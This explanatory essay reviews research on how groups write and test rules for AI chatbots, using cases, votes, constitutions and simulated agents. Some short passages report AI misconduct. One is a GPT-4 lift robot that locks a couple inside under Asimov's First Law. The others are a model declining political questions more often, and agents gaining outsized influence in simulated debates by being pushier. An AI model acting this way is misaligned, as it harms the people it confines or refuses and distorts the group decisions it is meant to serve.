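Kuo and colleagues tested PolicyCraft in two university classes, where students had to decide how they could use generative AI in their coursework. The researchers randomly split each class into two groups. One group used the full system, and the other used a baseline version that let students write, edit and discuss policies but not create or vote on cases. Both groups started from the same three draft policies. After three days, each group voted on its own policies, and the instructors turned the most popular ones into the real course rules.

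| | Class 1, baseline | Class 1, with cases | Class 2, baseline | Class 2, with cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Policies written | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Policies with majority support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |
| Mean vote entropy | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

"Majority support" was a demanding standard because upvotes had to exceed downvotes by more than half the number of students. In a group of 20 where everyone voted, a policy needed at least 16 upvotes. In both classes, vote entropy was lower with cases. A vote of 84% to 16% has an entropy of about 0.64, and a vote of 90% to 10% about 0.47.

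The two classes have similar percentages but different counts. In Class 1, the students with cases wrote twice as many well-supported policies as the baseline group. In Class 2, they wrote 8 and the baseline group wrote 7. The gap in Class 2 comes almost entirely from failed policies, of which the baseline group wrote 12 and the students with cases wrote 3. Cases seem to have helped the Class 2 students mainly by discouraging proposals that their classmates would reject.

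The homework rules may have widened the gap. Each student had to complete at least seven actions in each of three periods. Students with the full version could meet this quota by adding cases and reasons, while baseline students could only write, edit or discuss policies. Some of the 36 baseline policies that failed may have been written just to meet the quota.

### Sharing cases instead of just thinking of them

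The baseline students thought about cases too. When students reported what had prompted them to create or edit a policy, they named a specific case for 58% of changes with the full version and 53% with the baseline. The gap was larger for cases that someone else had shared, which prompted 32% of changes with the full version and 19% with the baseline. Many baseline students were presumably writing rules to fit examples they had never told anyone about.

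The survey results fit this explanation. Students who had used cases rated the statement that they could "easily understand why people agree or disagree with each other" about 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale. The difference (p = 0.006) remains significant after correcting for the five statements in the survey. However, students may feel they understand each other better than they do, so asking them to predict each other's votes would have been a harder test.

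The baseline also lacked PolicyCraft's built-in AI assistants, but they probably didn't cause the difference, because the 32 students who had them used them only 26 times in three days.

The experiment's main weakness is that each class had only one group with cases and one without. Students in a group influence each other, so one persuasive person could shift the vote on every policy. The statistical test for entropy (p = 0.02) treats the 80 policies as separate observations, although the same students voted on all the policies in their group. If you count groups instead, the group with cases did better in both classes, which would happen by chance one time in four. The effect is probably real, because the students' own reports also support it, but its size is very uncertain.

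The experiment also measured agreement about the wording of policies, and Ruth, Owen and Kit had that kind of agreement when they all upvoted the cowboy. In Class 1, a majority supported a baseline policy that instructors "need to provide clear guidance on what are the acceptable uses of AI". This policy left the guidance to instructors, although the students had been asked to write it.

A better test would be to give both groups new cases after the final vote and ask them whether their policies allow each one. If cases help people reach a shared understanding, the students who used them should give more similar answers. Kuo and colleagues didn't do this. The policies in their study also governed students, who can ask an instructor when a rule is unclear. An AI system will often respond without asking, so shared understanding may matter even more for its rules.

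### More detail and more repetition

Kuo and colleagues also asked university students from outside the two classes to rate the winning policies, without telling them how each set had been made. The ratings showed no significant difference in quality. One rater liked that the case-based policies made it easy to answer questions such as "If I am doing X, am I allowed to do Y?" Another thought they were so comprehensive that students and instructors might lose track of the rules.

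The two instructors also co-wrote the paper. One thought the case-based policies were much better, while the other called them "more nuanced but also more redundant" and found it hard to choose.

The policies on coding in Class 1 show what the raters were reacting to. The baseline group's policy has 17 words and lets students use "specific AI tools" to fix coding errors, without naming any. The case-based policy has 78 words and allows a broad outline of a program but not a step-by-step one. It also lets AI add comments to finished code if students review them. The case-based policy would settle many more arguments, but students would have more to remember.

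The winning case-based policies total about 620 words in Class 1, compared with about 460 for the baseline, and about 575 words in Class 2, compared with about 295. The case-based set in Class 1 is longer because it has more policies, although they are shorter on average (44 words against 65). Some of its 14 policies overlap. Four require students to credit the AI, and two allow them to use it to understand course material. The baseline policies overlap too, as two in Class 2 make students responsible for the accuracy of AI-generated information.

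When a group bases each policy on cases, it has little reason to combine the policies afterward. Both instructors had to do so before using them, and one wanted a separate stage for students to do this themselves.

### Fifteen weeks without a model to test

Unlike the students, a group writing rules for an AI system can run a rule and see what happens. The nine mental health experts who worked with OpenAI in early 2024 didn't have this option. Over 15 weeks, OpenAI and outside researchers held 19 online workshops where the experts worked on rules for how a model should respond to users' mental health questions. Feng and colleagues, who took part as researchers, report that the experts sorted example messages into categories, then drafted rules and voted on them.

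The experts had examples to discuss but no model that followed their draft rules. One expert said that playing down a client's feelings can be helpful in therapy, but that a model would struggle to tell when, so the group wrote a rule against it. They never saw what a model would do with that rule, such as whether it would still tell a nervous student that most people feel that way before an exam. Another expert said a rule that seems good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". The experts could have tried their rules on a public chatbot, but Feng and colleagues never saw anyone do so.

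The experts spent a lot of time on the exact wording of category labels, and some later regretted it. Example conversations led to more useful discussions. In one, an expert wanted the model to ask how severe a user's dark thoughts were and how long they had lasted. A second suggested asking the user to rate how safe they felt from 0 to 10, and a third suggested asking what they could afford for therapy.

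These workshops give good reason to let people test rules as they write them. But there was no comparison group of clinicians who had a model to test, so the workshops can't show how much testing would have improved the rules.

### An experiment with 22 experts

Feng and colleagues built PolicyPad in response, then tested it with 10 mental health experts and 12 legal experts in eight groups. Each group wrote for 25 minutes with the full system and 25 minutes with a simpler baseline. They wrote about the model's tone in one session and firm limits on its behaviour in the other, and the researchers varied the order.

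The baseline was fairly strong. It had a shared document and a chatbot that followed the draft policy, so the experts could test their rules at any time. They could also ask for the opening messages of the prepared scenarios. The full system put whole scenarios next to the draft, let experts show the group a particular response, and added a few other aids.

To measure novelty, the researchers compared the experts' statements with OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution, and principles from earlier workshops with legal experts. They judged 40 statements from the full system (51.9%) and 10 from the baseline (18.2%) to be novel, which implies totals of about 77 and 55 statements. Many of the novel statements described when the model should hand over to a human, what it should ask first, or how to follow a particular professional procedure. For example, one group wanted the model to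 tell people about crisis services "succinctly and without much additional text".

Experts from other groups in the same field then rated the policies, typically giving both versions 4 out of 5. The full system had helped experts think of more things to say, but the two versions' ratings didn't differ significantly, either for agreement with the policies or for how well they covered the important considerations. With ratings at 4, there wasn't much room for improvement.

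The difference in novelty is large, but it's hard to know how much of it came from the scenarios. The full system also gave the experts three standards for a good policy, including that it draw on real professional practice. This led three of the four mental health groups to discuss motivational interviewing, a standard therapy technique, and they put some of it into their policies. General documents like the Model Spec are unlikely to cover it, so a rule about it could count as novel even if nobody had opened a scenario.

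The full system also suggested rules when a group edited a response. The experts accepted every suggestion, even some they thought were imperfect, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 40 novel statements began as suggestions. The demonstration of the full system was ten minutes longer, which gave the experts more time to explore. Half of the mental health experts had also attended the OpenAI workshops, where participants helped design PolicyPad.

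Novelty is also an imperfect measure. GPT-4.1 removed statements it classified as not novel under three different definitions. Two of the researchers judged the rest, and at first they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.41). Specific rules are also more likely to be novel than general ones, regardless of quality.

PolicyPad's experiment provides little evidence about finding disagreement, since the experts rarely challenged anyone in their own group. It does support PolicyCraft's result that people look for shared cases even when the software doesn't provide them. With the baseline, one expert asked to share her screen so the others could see a response, and experts pasted text from scenarios into the shared document. Both experiments therefore compared organised use of cases with improvised use, and may understate the difference between using cases and using none.

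### A thousand people vote on principles

A much larger group wrote rules without cases. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 adults in the United States for principles that an AI chatbot should follow. Participants cast 38,252 votes on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained.

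To choose among them, software first sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. It then scored each statement *s* by multiplying together the estimated probability that a member of each group *g* would agree with it:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the 0.723 needed for inclusion. Multiplying the two rates prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. The researchers reworded the included statements as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", and trained a model on them.

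The votes showed little conflict. On a scale from 0 (everyone votes the same way) to 1 (an even split), the median statement scored 0.25, equivalent to a vote of 87.5% to 12.5%. Huang and colleagues conclude that people tended to agree on how chatbots should behave. The voters did agree on the statements, but they never voted on a response, so we can't know how many would have agreed about what the chatbot should do with a particular message.

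One winning principle was that responses should be "as unbiased and objective as possible". When someone asked the model trained on the winning principles whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real. A comparison model trained on Anthropic's own principles refused to answer. But on survey questions about politics, the first model declined to give an opinion more often than the comparison model. Huang and colleagues think the emphasis on objectivity probably caused both behaviours. Some voters may have wanted both, while others may have expected an objective chatbot to answer political questions too. Showing voters a few example responses would have revealed any such disagreement before anyone trained a model.

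The public also approved a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which says a robot may not injure a human "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Asimov's three laws and had it play a robot operating a lift during a lockdown for a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware of the lockdown asked for the lobby, the model shut the doors and kept them inside. It eventually released them because keeping them longer might do more harm than good. Newer models may handle this better than GPT-4, but many people who would vote for the First Law would object to locking anyone in a lift.

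The model guided by principles the public voted on showed less social bias than the comparison model in all nine categories tested, and scored nearly the same in language and mathematics. However, Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its principles, and they left it to resolve conflicts between them.

### Different readers, different rules

Developers face the same problem when they write the rules themselves. He et al. adapted 56 rules from Claude's 2023 constitution and asked five open language models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of them. One differing answer was enough to count as disagreement,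 and the judges were models rather than people. But the result suggests that many rules that sound reasonable don't settle ordinary cases.

A longer document doesn't remove the problem. When Zhang and colleagues tested the Model Spec, all five OpenAI models' answers failed by majority vote of the three judges in 9.7% of the most divisive scenarios. That rose to 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. This kind of stress-testing matters for training because, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out, vague or conflicting principles leave a lot of discretion to whoever ranks the model's responses.

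Difficult cases can make a rule clearer. He et al. chose five rules and had one model interpret each in 12 ways borrowed from law, such as keeping close to the rule's wording or following its purpose. In one version of the method, they showed a second model some conversations on which these interpretations conflicted and asked it to rewrite the rule. They then tested the best rewrites on 5,000 other conversations. The average entropy for the rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity" fell from 0.413 to 0.033, and the other four rules also improved a lot. This is good evidence that a few hard cases can improve how a rule works on new cases, although people may not read rules as the model did.

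The rewrites also show how a rule can become clearer by requiring less. One original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the new version requires it to "not promote or condone" them. A soup recipe passes the new rule, but a strict reader could say it fails the old one because it does nothing to oppose torture. Most of the seven people who checked the selected rewrites thought the meaning hadn't changed substantially. Still, He and colleagues warn that a rule everyone reads the same way may not be what its writers intended.

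The clearest possible rule for the cowboy would be "never reply". Ruth, Owen and Kit would all read it the same way, but none of them would want it.

### What a short rule does better

A rule can cover situations that nobody has thought of. Students who have discussed only essays and code might not know what to do about a podcast assignment. One baseline policy in Class 2 would still apply, because it requires students to disclose how they used AI in any assignment. General rules can also work for training. *C3AI* (2025) describes earlier research in which a few broad principles were enough to make an assistant relatively harmless, while specific ones helped control finer details of its behaviour.

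Short rules are also easier for outsiders to check. Caputo argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution much more easily than the individual choices of crowd workers who rate responses. A large collection of cases is also harder to understand and debate than a short set of rules. Someone who joins the cowboy's server can read the bot's 16 tasks in a few minutes, but probably won't read all 165 saved cases. A member who thinks the bot treated them unfairly can point to a line in a task and ask the others to change it.

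Vague rules can be useful. He and colleagues note that lawmakers may be more willing to pass a vague law because each can expect it to mean what they want, and that loose wording can adapt to new circumstances. A group that needs a rule quickly may reasonably choose vague wording too. But courts and government agencies can later work out in public what a vague law means, whereas a model interprets a vague rule each time it responds, and the group may not notice for weeks.

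Courts can also consult records of what lawmakers said when they wrote a law. He and colleagues observe that the process for writing AI constitutions leaves no similar record. Saved cases could provide one. Kuo and colleagues suggest publishing a short version of each policy with some of the cases that students wrote, which would preserve the detail. If the friends adopt Owen's narrower trigger, it could still fit on one line, with the moved shift attached as an example of when the cowboy should keep quiet.

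## How can the choice of cases and reviewers mislead a group?

The case of the moved shift is worth attaching to the cowboy's rule because it split the friends, but for the same reason it's a poor guide to how often they disagree. Groups judge only a handful of the situations their bot might face, and the reviewers are usually only a few of the people affected. Either the choice of cases or the choice of reviewers can mislead a group about its rule or its own members.

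### Divisive cases make disagreement look common

Suppose the friends post 200 ordinary messages in a week, and the bot's behaviour would split the group on 10 of them, or 5%. Botender generates five cases, and four of them split the vote. Someone who saw only those five cases might think the friends disagree about the bot 80% of the time and suggest removing it, even though it nearly always suits everyone.

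*The Coverage Illusion* (2026) found a similar distortion in a working system that looks up articles to answer users' questions. Over 90% of the test questions written by a model needed extra processing by a language model, compared with only 27.8% of real users' queries. The paper attributes the gap to wording. Real queries averaged seven words, while the generated ones averaged 10 to 20 and used a wider vocabulary. Botender's selector also favours provocative cases, which should exaggerate the rate further.

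The exaggeration does no harm if the friends use the cases only to find faults in the rule, and generated tests may even be better for that. In one part of *CoverSynth* (2026), generated questions showed a clear difference between models in all 12 comparisons, while questions from people did so in only 4. The exaggeration becomes a problem when a group treats the share of divisive cases as a measurement.

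A group that wants to measure disagreement needs some ordinary messages too. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a test set that mixes real questions, expert-written questions that probe rare situations, and synthetic questions that fill the gaps. About 65% of the set stays the same between rounds so that the results are comparable. The friends could build a small set like this, as long as they count disagreements only among the real messages.

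### A few unanimous cases prove very little

Now suppose the friends agree on five cases in a row and decide that the rule needs no more work. If a share *q* of all situations would divide them, the chance that *n* randomly drawn cases are all unanimous is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest *q* compatible with that result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

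| Unanimous cases, drawn at random | Share of situations that could still be divisive |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 20 | up to 14% |
| 60 | up to 5% |
| 300 | up to 1% |

The 45% is an upper limit, and the true share is probably much lower. But five cases are too few to rule out a share that high, and the friends would need about 60 cases to bring the limit down to 5%.

They would also have to decide which messages to draw from. Most messages on the server don't need a response from the cowboy, so a random sample of 60 might include only two or three angry ones. The friends could instead draw only from messages the cowboy answered, but they would miss the ones he should have answered but didn't.

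Even this calculation doesn't work for generated cases, because it assumes that every situation has the same chance of coming up. Botender writes and selects its cases to expose problems, and nobody knows how the share of divisive cases it produces relates to the share in real use. Generating more wouldn't help, since 60 unanimous cases could all be of a kind the friends agree about.

Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may have missed some of the indie band's disagreements. Friends who agree on the cases it produces may therefore still disagree on others. Their agreement would be good evidence that they also agree on easier cases if the generator reliably found the hardest ones.

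### Situations that a model rarely writes

The generator may miss whole kinds of situation. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compared stories and ideas from language models with what people produced on the same topics. The models' output covered less of the human range than equally large samples of human writing, and it clustered near the middle. *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025) found a similar pattern in user stories, short descriptions of what someone wants from a piece of software. Models covered the basic requirements well, but students' stories were far more diverse than any model's.

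Generated questions can also omit a whole category of real ones. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared real questions with ones that a model had written from a set of documents. By design, all the generated questions could be answered from the documents. Nearly half of the real ones needed live information or a refusal, which standard generated tests don't check. Real users also asked repeatedly about the same few pages, so a system could do well on the generated test and still fail on those pages.

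These studies tested stories, software requirements and search questions, so they are only indirect evidence about a chatbot's manners. But the cowboy's cases could go wrong in the same way. The generated message about the moved shift ends with "I could honestly scream", which leaves little doubt about the writer's mood. A real friend might type "shift moved AGAIN lol", and the group could disagree about whether the friend is angry.

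*CoverSynth* tries to prevent gaps by giving the generator an explicit goal of covering different users, intentions and kinds of failure. A Discord group could do something similar by listing the kinds of people and arguments it knows from experience, then asking for cases about each. It could start by editing Botender's default description of the community. The list can still omit people and arguments that nobody remembers, so the group should keep adding real messages.

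### The order of the cases

People often judge a case differently depending on what they judged just before it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that this was as true of professional philosophers as of other people. Their later, larger study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

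Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar: flipping a switch that sends it towards one person instead, and pushing a hiker into its path. When the switch came first, 24% of participants gave the two actions the same moral rating, compared with 45% when the push came first. The order affected philosophers who claimed expertise on these puzzles, or who said they already had a stable opinion, as strongly as everyone else. Asking people to reflect roughly doubled the time they took but didn't reduce the effect. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed these findings.

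Wording made an even bigger difference. Philosophers also chose between a safe and a risky plan for dealing with a disaster. When the descriptions gave the number of people who would die, 79% chose the risky plan, compared with 32% when equivalent descriptions gave the number who would be saved. PolicyPad shows a short, AI-generated summary above each test conversation. A summary that mentions "venting" could easily produce a different vote from one that mentions "distress", so reviewers should probably read the conversation before the summary.

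Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, tested whether the order of legal cases affects people's judgments, mostly with members of the British public. In one case, starving sailors killed and ate their apprentice. Of the participants who judged only this case, 71% found the sailors guilty. Of those who had first judged a crew that drew lots to decide who would die, 92% did. In another experiment, changing the order turned a majority for granting a request into a majority against it. People weren't always aware of the influence. In an earlier version of the sailors' experiment, 61% thought the first case hadn't affected their second verdict.

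These were all life-or-death dilemmas, so order might have a smaller effect on a vote about a cowboy joke. It's also less clear that order affects the rules people end up with. In the 2012 study, order changed which moral principles philosophers endorsed, but the larger study didn't reproduce this result.

The choice of cases did affect principles in that study, at least for the non-philosophers. One principle was that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. It treats pushing the hiker and dropping the victim through a trapdoor alike, but 60% of those who had seen the push case endorsed it, compared with 50% of those who had seen the trapdoor case. Feng and colleagues warn that a different set of starting scenarios might have led PolicyPad's groups to different policies.

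An order effect isn't necessarily a mistake. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* points out that people may be updating their beliefs on new evidence. For example, the case of the crew that drew lots shows that the other sailors had a fairer option. Troop and Lagnado tested this explanation by having a prosecutor mention the option. This had no significant effect, though a brief remark may be less vivid than a whole case. If the friends learn something from the fifth case, they should vote again on the first.

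Another remedy is to show each member the cases in a different random order. This prevents one order from biasing the whole group, but it can also create disagreements. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored texts for subjectivity, each seeing them in a different order. One noticed giving lower scores after a run of very subjective texts, and the paper suggests that such effects may explain some of the differences between annotators. If Ruth and Owen saw different cases before the moved shift and split on it, a second vote in a new order would help show whether they really disagree.

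The order of the questions matters too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier study in which raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when a question about offensive language came first. A group that asks "Is this reply rude?" before "Is it appropriate?" may get a harsher verdict.

### Agreement that may not be real

PolicyPad's experts rarely challenged one another. Feng and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to seem diplomatic, especially with people they had just met. Half the groups included members who already knew each other, but the researchers didn't see this affect the quality of the discussion. The experts may also have agreed with one another, since people in the same profession share much of their training.

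In one of Troop and Lagnado's experiments, 85 students discussed the case of a murdered apprentice in small groups, agreed on a group verdict, and then gave their own verdicts individually. Only 11 departed from their group's verdict. Of the 85 students, 72% chose "guilty", the same share as among 29 students who had judged the case alone. Discussion hadn't changed the overall share of guilty verdicts, but it had left the students in nearly unanimous groups, some for conviction and some for acquittal.

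Some of this was bound to happen, because a group's majority usually decides its verdict. But Troop and Lagnado thought the match was closer than that would explain. They couldn't tell whether the dissenters had changed their minds or only wanted to appear consistent, because nobody had recorded the students' opinions before the discussion. A private vote beforehand would help. A server with enough volunteers could also have two groups review the same cases separately. If both groups are unanimous but reach opposite conclusions, neither should treat its verdict as the community's.

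Members also differ in power. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that Botender can do little to overcome a community's existing hierarchy. The groups in their field study were small and close-knit, and participants who reported little disagreement tended to be in the smallest communities. On a server with a strong leader, members may get few chances to take part, and those who do may hesitate to give a thumbs down to a response the owner likes. Hiding votes until everyone has voted keeps members from being swayed by each other's first votes, but the owner can still dominate the discussion afterwards.

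Leaders can also influence the result by deciding what people vote on. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) analysed 22 documents about public-sector technology in three American communities. They argue that official records of public participation preserve comments that fit an agency's categories and filter out more basic objections, such as demands not to use a system at all. Their method is interpretive, so it can't show how often this happens, but votes on cases can hide basic objections in the same way. A thumbs down could mean "the cowboy should have been kinder" or "no bot should comment on our arguments", and Botender would count both as a vote against one reply. Adding a third option, "no bot should answer this", would easily fix that.

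### People who aren't in the group

Botender's groups had at most six participants, on servers of up to 429 members. Suppose 21 members of the largest server, about 5%, are newcomers who find the cowboy insulting. Even if the organisers chose six participants at random, there would be a 74% chance of including none of the 21. With volunteers, that chance would probably be higher, since newcomers are less likely to come forward. *Who and What?* (2026) raises a similar concern about labelling hate speech. When few people judge each item, members of majority groups may be the only judges of many items, including some that attack minorities.

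Inviting everyone would also cause problems, because a discussion thread with even a hundred people would be hard to follow, and the Wikimedia community's Discord server has nearly 10,000 members. Kuo and colleagues suggest that members who know the community's norms edit the rules while others contribute cases. Members could also react to the bot's messages directly on Discord. This would bring in cases from many more people, but a small group would still write the rules.

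### Sending an AI agent instead

AI agents could also take part on people's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this with 746 people, using quotas to match the US population. Participants divided budgets among priorities in AI safety, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each person tried three processes in random order and rated their satisfaction with each:

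| Process | What happens | Mean satisfaction (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct discussion | The person debates with four AI agents playing invented people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | An agent interviews the person, then debates for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviews the person and writes the policy alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches a separate satisfaction questionnaire, but on the ten-point ratings in the table, the agents closed just over half of the gap. Still, participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, which is encouraging for people who would otherwise have no say.

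But even the "direct" discussion was with AI agents, so the experiment didn't compare agents with a meeting of real people. Anthis and colleagues asked participants which they would prefer, and their answers were evenly split. Satisfaction is also weak evidence of accurate representation, because people may like a process that distorts their views.

Some evidence suggests that agents could distort a group's decisions. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence on the budget when they were instructed to write more or cooperate less, and when they spoke later. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on other models. If Owen learned to write a pushier prompt than Kit, the group's decision would move towards Owen's view for no good reason. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how much each agent can say, but they haven't tested this.

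An earlier stage of the project is more worrying for a group that wants to find its disagreements. Anthis and colleagues first had agents draft policies for simulated people in 1,000 discussions. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The simulated people had accepted general wording as readily as Ruth, Owen and Kit upvoted the cowboy. To create real conflict, the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another.

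Simulations can also create false disagreements. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen (2026) had four language models answer surveys as particular kinds of people. None predicted individuals' answers better than the best simple statistical method, and the models produced differences between groups that real people didn't show. This is a stronger objection to simulating participants from demographic details than to basing each simulation on an interview with a real person, as Anthis and colleagues did in their main experiment.

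Even an accurate agent leaves its owner out of the discussion. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after their agents' discussion. The difference is small, but people review cases together largely to hear each other's reasons. Agents might be more useful before the meeting, when they could vote on several hundred cases. The members could then discuss the cases the agents disagreed on, along with a random sample of the rest in case the agents agreed where the members would not.
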